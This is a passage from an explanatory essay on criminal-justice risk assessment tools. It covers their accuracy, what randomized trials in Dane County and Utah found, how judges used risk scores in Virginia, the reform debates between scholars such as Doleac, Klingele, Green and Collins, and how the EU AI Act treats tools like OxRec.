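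Researchers also disagree about what counts as a judge's mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia were systematically lenient toward young defendants, who reoffend more than older ones. This looks like an error if judges are scored only on prediction, but it may be deliberate, since courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their actions. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly to avoid this problem, because the law in their setting required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that this solves it, because they expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers at bail hearings too. If so, earlier research has overstated both the judges' errors and the benefit of correcting them.

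### How accurate are the tools now?

Reviews of validation studies find similar, modest accuracy for most tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A 2022 review of nine tools used at sentencing found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so the extreme results probably come largely from small samples. An older analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries reported average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offenses. The Dutch validation of OxRec found a typical AUC of 0.68.

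Very few of these studies report calibration, so for many tools nobody has published whether the predicted outcome occurs for about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk. The pretrial review found that tools predicted about equally well across racial groups in most of its 11 studies, but three reported weaker predictions for defendants of color.

Machine learning has changed this less than one might expect. Most tools in use still rely on older statistical methods, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world exception, a forecasting system that Pennsylvania's parole board has used. In simulations, machine learning only sometimes beats the older methods. It helps most with data that contain complicated patterns, such as images, sound or text. Risk tools usually use a short list of facts, such as age, past offenses and pending charges, which limits how well any method can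 predict.

Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool for Virginia, but even under ideal conditions, its predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. That roughly corresponds to a modest AUC. Suppose half of a group has a 22 percent chance of reoffending and the other half a 38 percent chance. A tool that sorted everyone into the correct half would explain about 3 percent of the variation and have an AUC of 0.60. It would help an official plan for a thousand people, but it would be wrong about a great many of them.

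### What a group rate says about one person

If a risk score is well calibrated, police will rearrest about 30 of every 100 people given a 30 percent risk, but the score doesn't show which 30. The same score can also describe two kinds of uncertainty. In one group of 100 people, everyone might have the same 30 percent chance, with the outcome depending on luck, such as whether an old friend calls or a patrol car passes. In another group, 30 people might be certain to be rearrested and 70 certain not to be. Both groups would produce about 30 rearrests, and because each person lives through the follow-up period only once, no validation study can tell the groups apart. Better information could eventually separate the people in the second group, but not those in the first.

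A person also belongs to many groups at once, and the risk estimate depends on which one is used. In the federal data used to test PATTERN, the general recidivism rate was 47 percent for all released men and 31 percent for men in the low category. Both rates are correct for a man in the low category, but the second uses more facts about him. A tool that used different facts would give him a third rate.

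Critics argue that the state should not lock someone up because of what other people with similar characteristics did, which was part of Holder's objection to risk scores at sentencing. Supporters answer that a judge who thinks a defendant seems risky is also generalizing from other people, but less carefully. That reply is stronger for bail hearings, where the law requires a prediction, than for sentencing, where a judge can decide without one.

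### Seventy-eight models and the same prisoners

The choice of formula adds another kind of uncertainty. Two tools can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, because they make mistakes on different people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens among prisoners in Catalonia.

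Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009. It combines 20 facts about a prisoner that cannot change, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 that can, such as level of education. Prison staff consider the resulting risk level when they advise on parole and prison conditions. RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. This is a stricter outcome than rearrest, but applying the legal definition by hand takes so long that the prison service has rarely updated its data.

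Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the definition into a program, and used the program to label about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019. They then found 78 simple scoring systems that were almost equally accurate on the training data and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. The weights these systems gave to the same facts differed considerably.

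The researchers tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of them. For the remaining 560 or so, the prediction depended on which model the prison service picked. Two models chosen at random disagreed on 9 percent of all prisoners, or roughly 30 percent of those 560.

Singh and Castillo regard this as fairly reassuring. Models with these error rates could in theory disagree far more, and earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found that they did. The researchers excluded any model in which progress in prison could raise a person's score, which may have left them with similar models. Most of the prisoners the models disagreed about were close to the line between the two predictions, where a small change in any weight could move them across it.

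For the disputed cases, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. If even one of the 78 models predicts that someone will stay out of prison, that prediction is used. Castillo (2026) summed up the idea in a November post as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". The idea borrows from the legal principle that courts should resolve doubt in a defendant's favor. The table shows approximate numbers of mistakes among the 1,881 people, calculated from the study's error rates.

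| Method | Returned to prison but not flagged | Flagged but did not return | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 465 | 70 | 535 |
| One new scoring system (average of ten) | 95 | 570 | 665 |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 170 | 370 | 540 |
| Flag nobody | 555 | 0 | 555 |

RisCanvi, the tool Catalonia uses now, flags so few people that it makes almost as many mistakes as a rule that flags nobody. The lowest-score rule applies a principle meant to protect prisoners from doubtful predictions, but compared with RisCanvi, it wrongly flags about 300 more people who did not return to prison. It also misses about 300 fewer who did return, so the two make about the same number of mistakes. Whether the rule is an improvement depends, as with PATTERN's cut points, on how bad each kind of mistake is.

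The rule may also work partly for a reason that has little to do with disagreement, which is that choosing the lowest of 78 scores partly corrects for skewed training data. More than half of the people in that data had returned to prison, against 29 percent of those in the test, because the researchers could not yet confirm who among the recent releases had stayed out. Models trained on such data tend to rate people too high. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with a complex machine-learning method, but that method did no better than the simple scoring systems, so the prison service would gain little by giving up a formula that people can check by hand.

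### What happened when courts adopted the tools

Most studies of adoption compare a court before and after it introduced a tool, or compare places with and without one. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 such studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15 percent lower. If 40 percent of people would have gone to jail without a tool, about 30 percent would go with one, which is a large change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low. Counties that adopt a risk tool often change their bail rules, budget or judges in the same period, so the differences may not be due to the tool alone.

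In Kentucky, the early effect of risk assessments on bail decisions faded, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). When the state first required the assessments, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

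This evidence shows that judges changed the conditions they set, and then largely changed them back, but not whether the released people committed more or fewer crimes than they would have otherwise. Statewide averages can also hide differences between courts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, citing the same study, note that before the law passed, rural defendants in Kentucky were about 8 percentage points more likely than urban and suburban ones to be in jail awaiting trial.

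Other courts have departed from recommendations at least as often. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66 percent of the time.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia offers much better evidence, because its rules let researchers separate the tool's effect from other factors. In the early 2000s the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison, if the score was low. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence. Judges kept the final decision.

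Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cut point. These people are nearly identical except for the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cut point must come from the recommendation. Nonviolent defendants just below the line were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above their line were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below, and their sentences were 34 percent longer. The scores influenced judges, but most people whom the nonviolent tool recommended for diversion still did not receive it.

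The researchers then measured the tool's overall effect by comparing changes in outcomes for defendants it covered with changes for those it did not. For nonviolent offenders, neither the chance of incarceration nor the average sentence changed. Judges had shifted punishment from low scorers to high scorers without reducing the total. If the scores had given judges new information about who was dangerous, this shift should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

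Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so the data did not support the idea that prison made people more likely to offend later and cancelled out the benefit of locking up high scorers. The judges' treatment of young people explains more. Youth raises a person's score sharply, but judges often diverted young defendants anyway. After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, and young people's sentences would have grown by 53 percent relative to older defendants' instead of 12 percent.

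According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the simulation, following the tool strictly would also have sent fewer people to prison and shortened sentences, but slightly increased reoffending. Virginia's lawmakers might have accepted that increase, since they had wanted to keep low-risk people out of prison. These changes were not tested in practice because judges did not follow the tool strictly.

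Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The gap did grow in the courts where judges responded most strongly to the scores, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. A better formula would have addressed only the first cause.

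A survey of Virginia's judges helps explain the uneven response. Some called the score a useful aid, while others strongly disliked it. One judge reported giving the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training in the tool, and some were not fully aware that it was available. The researchers also found that judges used alternatives to prison more in areas with more treatment for addiction and mental illness.

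### Two randomized trials

A randomized trial avoids most of the problems of before-and-after studies because chance alone decides which cases involve a score. In the Dane County trial, which covered 1,891 cases, researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the PSA report. When judges had the report, they followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. But the rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly between the two groups, and this held for men and women and across races. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions that reviews this research, describes the PSA's effect on both judges' decisions and defendants' behavior as small.

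The 70 percent figure does not measure the tool's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without it, as with the Dutch probation officers and OxRec. The trial also found no difference, but it could have missed a modest effect. About 30 percent of defendants had each of the main outcomes. If half of the cases were in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points in either direction.

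A second trial was about five times as large. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 arrests in four Utah counties. Utah's judges make the first decision about release without a hearing, based on the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history they choose to look up online. The researchers randomly assigned each defendant so that the judge saw the PSA report for either all of that person's arrests or none of them. This analysis covers only each person's first arrest. The trial left out an unknown number of people because the software could not read their out-of-state records and so could not score them.

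The table below is calculated from percentages published by Imai and colleagues. "Release" means that the judge required no cash bail, though the person might still stay in jail for another reason, such as an older case.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 18% | 24% |
| Released, where the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Released, where the PSA did not recommend it | 15% | 16% |
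| New arrest within two years | 16% | 17% |

The report influenced Utah's judges, who released about 5 more people in every 100, almost entirely in cases where the PSA recommended release. They still demanded cash bail in most of those cases, and were much harsher overall than the PSA recommended. New arrests were slightly more common among the people whose judges saw the report, but the difference was less than one percentage point and could easily be chance in a sample of this size. On this evidence, Milgram's supporters can defend the PSA as a tool that got more people out without cash bail and without a detectable rise in crime. The effect is small next to the 66 percent of cases in which the PSA recommended release.

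Dane County's judges already made better decisions than the PSA, and following it more closely would have made them harsher. Utah's judges were far stricter than the PSA and became a little less strict. To predict what a tool will do, a county therefore needs to know how its own judges decide now, which an AUC from another state doesn't measure.

Imai and colleagues also explain why even a perfect forecast might not improve decisions. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases someone without conditions, but a judge also needs to know what will happen if she sets bail or detains him. Suppose one man has a 50 percent chance of a new arrest if released without bail and a 48 percent chance with it, while another man's chance falls from 20 percent to 5. A risk score ranks the first man higher, but bail lowers the second man's risk far more. Some people may even become more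 likely to offend if they lose a job because of a few days in jail.

They propose a "triage score" instead, which would rank people by how much a particular decision changes the outcome and would also count the harm of detaining someone who would have done nothing wrong. They have not built one for any court. For their analysis, they have to assume that they saw everything that influenced the judge. That is plausible in Utah, where judges decide from files the researchers obtained, but it would be much harder to defend in a courtroom where the defendant speaks.

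### Software that lawyers did not use

Even accurate predictions can go unused, as happened with a group of defense lawyers. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, a machine-learning program that predicted a client's likely sentence. Such a forecast could help a client decide whether to accept a plea offer. The lawyers had expressed strong interest before receiving the program, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

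The lawyers used the program so little that the researchers could not estimate its effect on sentences, which leaves open whether it would have helped clients. In interviews, lawyers doubted that the benefit was worth a change in routine. Some distrusted the program because it lacked information they had, even though its predictions were better than theirs. Others had ethical concerns about how the researchers had designed it. These lawyers had good reason to want better forecasts for their clients, so their resistance can't be explained by the hostility to reform that people sometimes attribute to judges.

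Even in laboratory studies, where people have to look at an algorithm's prediction, they seldom change their own. In one experiment, participants did so in only 7 percent of cases. In another, participants who saw the algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

### Scores as cover

Judges can also use risk scores to defend their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. These judges cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A high score helped them defend a strict decision when they were under pressure to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions the law allows, and avoid public criticism. Interviews can't show how often this happens,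 or whether the same judges would have been just as strict without a score.

Virginia's sex offender tool may have given judges cover for leniency. The state designed it only to allow longer sentences for high scorers, but after its introduction, incarceration rates and average sentences for sex offenders fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically by giving them a document to point to if someone they released committed a serious crime. Such a release may cause a public outcry, while unnecessary imprisonment seldom does. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They offer it as a possible explanation and did not test it directly, but it would explain why sentences fell.

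## Should the tools be repaired, restricted or abandoned?

Utah's judges released more people without cash bail when they saw the PSA report, but Virginia's judges imposed as much prison time with risk scores as they had before. People who accept both findings can still disagree about whether to keep the tools, because they want different things from the courts. A county official who wants fewer defendants held on cash bail can cite Utah's result as a reason to keep them, while someone who wants a much smaller prison system can cite Virginia's as a reason to abandon them.

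In the 2010s, politicians of both parties wanted more risk scoring. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) reports that the share of Americans living in a place with a pretrial risk tool rose from 10 percent in 2013 to 25 percent in 2017. In 2017, Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced a bill to replace money bail with risk assessments. Prosecutors and criminal defense organizations also supported the tools. Although they all backed the tools, some supporters mainly wanted to detain fewer people, while others mainly wanted to choose better whom to detain.

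### Test more, and drop what fails

One response to disappointing results is to run more tests. Jennifer Doleac, the economist who studied Virginia's tool with Megan Stevenson, now works at Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA. In *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions*, a Davis Vanguard interview about her book, she says that most good ideas will not work and that policymakers should "aim to fail fast".

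Doleac's main example of a failed reform is Ban the Box, laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Supporters expected more people with records to get interviews. She says studies found no improvement in their employment and a wider racial gap in hiring. Employers who could no longer ask about convictions used race, age and education to guess who had one, and turned away more young Black men with little schooling. She adds that Clean Slate laws, which clear some records automatically, have so far had no effect on employment either.

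Her main example of a success is DNA databases. Researchers compared people convicted just before and just after new laws required DNA samples, and found that being in the database cut reoffending by about 40 percent. A DNA sample makes repeat offenders easier to catch, which should raise recorded reoffending, so the fall is more convincing than a similar fall would be for most programs.

Doleac's study of Virginia's tool is the kind of test she recommends, though she was not talking about risk scores when she recommended it. A state that followed her advice would have changed or dropped the tool after the study's disappointing results. Such testing can improve a tool's design, but it does not correct the records, and poor records may lead researchers to the wrong answer.

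Even people who know the data well can misread them. In the Center for Court Innovation's *Why Data Doesn't Stick* (2022), Fordham law professor John Pfaff discusses a claim often made by supporters of New York's bail reform: 2 percent or fewer of the people released before trial are rearrested for a violent felony. Pfaff had used the figure before he realized that it compared the arrests made in one month with everyone on release that month. Suppose 100 people are each on release for seven months, and police arrest two more of them every month. The monthly rate is always 2 percent, but by the end police have arrested 14 of the 100. The records in this example are correct, and the error comes from using a monthly rate to describe the whole release period.

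Pfaff also objects to the usual cost-benefit calculation for prison, which compares the crimes prevented with the money spent and leaves out the harm that jail does to the people inside. In the cut-point formula, this omission amounts to setting F, the harm of wrongly restricting someone, far too low.

Some reformers think that insisting on tests is itself harmful. *Our Evidence-Based Obsession*, an Inquest essay by a doctoral student in sociology, makes three objections. A randomized trial estimates the effect of one program in one place at one time, so researchers can't test a broad change such as a large shift of money from prisons to neighborhoods. Police and prison agencies own the data and can refuse researchers they consider too critical. Waiting for proof also takes time. The prison population fell by an average of 2.7 percent a year from its 2009 peak to 2022, and at that pace the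 incarceration rate would not return to its 1972 level until 2069. The essay adds that nobody demanded randomized trials before building the prisons, so it is unclear why reformers should need them to reverse course.

Doleac proposes failing fast, which means trying many things and measuring them as they run. The objection about delay would be stronger against a rule that nothing may change until a study approves it. Ban the Box shows why the measurement is necessary. The objection about access is harder to answer. Researchers could analyze OxRec's errors and Utah's bail decisions only because officials opened their files, and Michigan has not explained how it calculated its 30 percent gain.

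### Keep the tools, but watch what they are for

In *The Promises and Perils of Evidence-Based Corrections*, Klingele (2016), a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, worries mainly that a program can pass every test of effectiveness and still give the state more power over the people in it. She thinks risk tools are valuable when judges use them to check their own biases or to avoid over-punishing low-risk people, but she argues that agencies can use the same tools to extend their control.

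Some tools score a person's needs as well as risk, and COMPAS reports needs such as "family criminality" and "socialization failure". An officer who sees such a label may order classes or counseling, and missing one of these added appointments may break the terms of probation and lead to jail. In states that have examined why their prisons grew, one common cause is that officials revoke probation and parole at high rates.

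Extra supervision can also backfire. Klingele cites studies in which low-risk people who had to attend programs or meet often with their officers were more likely to reoffend than those who were mostly left alone. Officers may catch more of the offenses these people commit, but the programs may also disrupt participants' jobs and introduce them to higher-risk people.

Klingele describes three ways in which reformers invite this. They forget that earlier experts were just as confident when they recommended psychosurgery and forced sterilization as scientific treatment for crime. They oversell tools, pressing agencies to adopt them without ensuring that anyone can maintain them. Texas used one risk tool unaltered until 2015, though its reliability was highly suspect and the state's own practitioners had little faith in it. They also wrongly present moral duties as techniques. Studies show that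 people more readily obey officials who treat them fairly, but Klingele thinks officials should be fair because it is right. She thinks that teaching fairness as a way to get compliance turns it into manipulation.

Defenders answer that any fall in the prison population is better than another forty years of growth, and that critics who hold out for purer reform relieve nobody's suffering. Klingele says that evidence-based reform's lack of ambition would be forgivable if a modest reduction were the worst that could come of it. But she doubts that the reduction has been large. The Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a partnership between the Justice Department and private groups, has promoted risk tools and other data-driven measures in 34 states. A 2013 study, written partly by people who had helped start the initiative, found no significant difference between the early participants and other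 states in how many people they sent to prison or for how long.

Later events in New Jersey, which had adopted the PSA as part of its bail reform, support her warning that officials can reverse a reform. As Green describes it, police rearrested several people who had been released while facing gun charges, and the attorney general's office then pressed the courts to recommend detention for everyone arrested on those charges, whatever their score. The state later extended this policy to more offenses. New Jersey's officials changed only what the court does with a score, not the records or weights behind it. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that detains immigrants, changed its own risk tool so that it recommended detention in every case.

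Klingele proposes that agencies use staff discussions and partnerships with outside researchers to monitor whether their practices shrink or enlarge the system. This addresses how agencies use the tools but leaves the records and formulas as they are. Its weakness is that the agencies would be monitoring themselves. She gives no figure or event that should make an agency stop using a tool. The Dutch probation service kept using OxRec for months after inspectors reported the tool's faults to the organizations' boards.

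### Look for causes instead of predicting people

Other critics think it is a mistake to predict individuals' behavior at all. In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues argue that a judge can learn from a risk score whom to worry about but not what would help. A predictor can be strongly linked to rearrest without causing it, so an agency that addresses the predictor may not reduce rearrests.

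They take an example from Seth Prins and Adam Reich. Many tools score "antisocial" attitudes, including resentment of the police. Suppose that heavy policing causes both resentment and rearrest. In the two invented districts from earlier, police rearrest 12 percent of released people in heavily patrolled Riverside and 6 percent in Hillside, whatever each person thinks of the police.

| | Riverside | Hillside | Both districts |
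|---|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People who resent the police | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Rearrested, among the resentful | 72 | 12 | 84 (10.5%) |
| Rearrested, among everyone else | 48 | 48 | 96 (8%) |

Across the two districts, resentful people are more likely to be rearrested, so a statistician would be right to add some points for resentment. An agency might then pay for therapy to reduce it. Even if the therapy worked for everyone, police would still rearrest 180 people, because the patrols would be the same.

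If nearly every defendant is poor, poverty does little to help a risk tool tell them apart, so its developers will leave it out even though it might be a major cause of crime. Prins and Reich describe this mistake as confusing the causes of crime with the causes of differences between individuals. Green argues that because a score locates risk in a person, it encourages doing something to that person, usually locking him up, when better housing, health care and work would do more to reduce crime across the population.

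Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning only to suggest possible causes, which researchers would then test, ideally by randomly assigning people to an intervention or a comparison group. Court reminders show how this differs from prediction. If a court starts texting people the dates of their hearings, fewer will miss them. A tool built on older cases will keep predicting the old rate, and Green cites scholars who call the results "zombie predictions". Retraining the tool would correct its predictions but would not itself get more people to court.

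Testing of this kind is difficult. In a survey published in 2006, only 16 percent of evaluations in American criminal justice had used randomized experiments. Some people consider it wrong to withhold possible help from a vulnerable comparison group. Most trials also still measure success by rearrest, which has label bias. Random assignment solves part of that problem because both groups live under the same policing, but not when the intervention itself changes how closely officials watch someone, as intensive supervision does.

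The more serious objection is that a judge must decide now whether to release or hold a defendant, and can't wait for a study of housing. Barabas and colleagues reply that the bail decision is itself an intervention, and that the useful question, as with the triage score proposed after the Utah trial, is which conditions would lower this person's risk. They cite research in which high bail, which often keeps people in jail until trial, increased reoffending in the long run. Their reply works best where researchers have tested the options. Otherwise the judge still has to guess, and a score may help her guess a little better.

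Green would abandon the tools even so. He argues that their effects depend on the politics around them, and that prosecutors, judges and legislators mostly face pressure to detain. He also thinks scores make detention respectable. It was not until 1987, in *United States v. Salerno*, that the Supreme Court upheld detaining defendants before trial because they seem dangerous, and two of the dissenting justices called the practice incompatible with fundamental rights. Green thinks reformers who promise to detain the right people have already accepted that practice.

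Green's premise that a tool's effect depends on who controls it can also be used to argue against his conclusion. If he is right, officials who want to release people can use a tool to do so, and Utah's judges did release a few more. Green judges reforms by whether they move toward a world without prisons, and Utah's extra releases count for little by that standard. But a reader who welcomes those releases can accept nearly all of his evidence and still reject his conclusion.

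### Abolish the evidence-based approach

Doleac and Barabas disagree about risk scores but agree that careful measurement should guide reform. Law professor Erin Collins rejects that assumption in *Abolishing the Evidence-Based Paradigm* (2022). As she defines the evidence-based approach, reformers collect data on how the system works, prefer numbers to other kinds of evidence, and use the results to make the system more efficient. She argues that each of these commitments is a political choice and that together they protect the system from deeper change.

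Her first argument is about the word "effective". Reformers usually count a policy as effective if it reduces recidivism, because that saves money and is supposed to make the public safer. Both benefits depend on what gets counted, and a recidivism rate leaves out police violence and the harm of losing a home. She thinks this measure makes no sense in bail cases, because a defendant who has not been convicted cannot yet "reoffend".

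Her second argument concerns the burden of proof. In Inquest's *The Evidence-Based Trap*, she discusses President Biden's campaign promise to end jail for people who cannot pay court debts. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, proposed that his administration begin with research, including pilot tests and data on what it costs to assess whether a person can pay. Collins thinks the harm was already plain, and that asking for studies first lets the present system continue by default. People jailed under that system could have described the harm, but their accounts do not count as evidence under this approach.

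Supporters of data-driven reform reasonably argue that laws need votes, and that theirs is the approach that both conservative groups such as Right on Crime and left-leaning research institutes can support. Collins replies that both sides can support it because it does not change who holds power. She accepts that most reformers mean well and are not trying to preserve the system.

A harder objection is that dropping a standard of evidence does not give power to the people she wants to hear from. Politicians who favor longer sentences also have moral convictions and moving stories, and someone who argues from experience alone cannot show that the other side's experience is misleading. Pfaff doubts that data sways the public very much, and credits bail reform in New York to people who lobbied their legislators. But the state then rolled the reform back repeatedly, without evidence that the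 reform had caused the rise in crime.

Collins would keep using statistics, but she would have the communities most affected by policing and prison set the questions, and she would consider who produced the numbers. Saifee, in *Aggregation at the Bottom*, gives examples of what this can achieve. Men in a New York state prison noticed that they kept meeting people from their own neighborhoods. They collected zip codes and found that 75 percent of the state's prisoners came from seven neighborhoods in New York City. In Louisiana, a prisoner who helped others with their cases saw that non-unanimous juries had convicted many of them. He pressed lawyers to challenge the rule, and the courts rejected the challenges partly for lack of data on the rule's present effects. Journalists then gathered the data and found that Black defendants were 30 percent more likely than white defendants to be convicted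 by a split jury. Voters ended the practice for future trials.

Saifee describes a randomized trial in Chicago that offered jobs and cognitive behavioral therapy to more than 2,400 men at high risk of gun violence. An algorithm using police data picked some of the men, and neighborhood outreach workers referred others. Over 20 months, among men referred by outreach workers, the program cut arrests for shootings and homicides by 79 percent and the number of times the men were shot or killed by 43 percent. The effects differed between the two routes, which Saifee attributes to information that the outreach workers had and the algorithm lacked. The outreach workers may have been better at judging who would benefit from the program, which is a different skill from judging who is at risk.

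The trial helps both Collins and her opponents. It shows that local knowledge can be very valuable, but demonstrating this took a randomized experiment with thousands of men. Similarly, in the jury campaign, the prisoner's observation persuaded voters only after somebody had counted the verdicts.

Community groups have also collected data on officials. A bail fund, which pays bail for people who can't afford it, sent volunteers to watch more than 100 hearings after a newly elected prosecutor had promised to end cash bail. In 70 percent of the cases where the magistrate set cash bail, the prosecutor had asked for a higher amount. Barabas (2020), in *Beyond Bias*, wants more research of this kind. Two years earlier she had proposed using risk tools for diagnosis, but here she goes further, arguing that researchers should stop measuring people's tendency to commit crime and study how the state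 comes to treat some people as criminals.

Barabas's reason is partly historical. In the early twentieth century, American scholars attributed high crime figures among European immigrants to poverty and called for help, but attributed high figures among Black Americans to inherent defects and called for control. Correcting the figures would not have prevented this, because the scholars interpreted the same kind of number differently for each group. Better records and fairer formulas cannot fix that problem, so Barabas thinks that work on "bias" misses the point. But somebody still has to decide which conduct to count, and her own program depends on court and police records as much as Doleac's does.

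### What American law asks of a score

Courts and legislatures have mostly chosen to restrict the tools lightly. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis in 2016, its justices stressed that judges need information about the limits of risk scores. Such a warning changes neither the records nor the tool, and a judge can't tell from it whether a particular score is wrong.

Somebody has to check the inputs to find that out, but Barabas and colleagues report that defendants usually receive their final score without the data or the calculation behind it. A man whose file wrongly lists a dismissed charge as a conviction would see only that he is rated high risk. Green recounts that a prisoner in New York was refused parole in 2016 because a rehabilitation coordinator had answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although he had had no disciplinary infractions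 in ten years. Anyone who could see both the answer and his prison file could have spotted the contradiction.

Giving people the inputs to their risk scores is therefore one of the few measures that would improve the records themselves. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) lists this among the possible benefits of risk tools, since a defendant and his lawyer could review the data and have errors corrected, which they cannot do with a judge's private impression. The report, which President Biden ordered in October 2023 and the department delivered on December 3, 2024, advises agencies to use a tool only after evaluating how well it predicts, whether it is biased and whether it suits the local population, which are all matters of tool design. It is only advice to agencies and gives defendants no right to see their data.

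Some state laws instead give scores more weight. By the time Klingele wrote, states including Arizona, Idaho, Louisiana and Pennsylvania had laws on giving judges risk information at sentencing, and many more required their corrections agencies to use risk tools. Georgia limited its drug courts, which supervise treatment as an alternative to ordinary punishment, to people at medium or high risk, so a low score could keep someone out of that treatment regardless of need. When a law ties a consequence directly to a risk category, defenders of the tools can no longer use their usual argument that the score is only one piece of information, and an error in a single record can decide the outcome.

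### What the European Union bans and regulates

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to regulate such tools by law. It sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk, and two of its categories cover crime prediction.

The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or assessing their personality traits. It does not prohibit systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), conclude that OxRec would be prohibited if no human were involved in the final judgment.

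The Act permits other AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, but it classes them as "high-risk" and sets strict requirements. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, make the system accurate, robust and transparent enough, and design it so that humans can oversee it.

The prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for stand-alone systems, which include risk tools. The delay leaves time to write technical standards, and a developer who follows the published standards will be presumed to comply. The Dutch ministry wants OxRec back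 in use, and the service could bring it back before the high-risk rules apply.

The prohibition rules out certain uses altogether, so it affects neither records nor design. The high-risk rules are mainly about design. A developer who had to demonstrate accuracy would have a good reason to run the kind of check that would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. The rules on data quality apply to the data a developer uses to build and test a system, but they don't require anyone to find out why a court never reported a dismissal.

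### Is a formula from 1972 artificial intelligence?

All of this depends on whether a risk tool counts as AI. The Dutch inspectorate decided that OxRec counts as AI and that the three tools for sexual offenses do not. Bijlsma and colleagues, who include specialists in criminal law, AI and forensic psychiatry, think both conclusions are less certain than the inspectors suggested.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The system may adapt after people start using it, but it does not have to, so OxRec is not excluded because its weights stay fixed, as they do in most machine-learning systems. The dispute is therefore about whether OxRec "infers" in the Act's sense.

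OxRec uses the Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972 for studying how long patients survive. The inspectors reasoned that OxRec's developers had trained it on Swedish prisoners, each labeled by whether and when they reoffended, and that the relation between the facts about a prisoner and the risk came from those data. Supervised machine learning works the same way.

The European Commission's guidelines exempt very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues reject the argument that risk scores qualify for this exemption, because no rule of thumb that simple could reproduce a formula that combines many risk factors.

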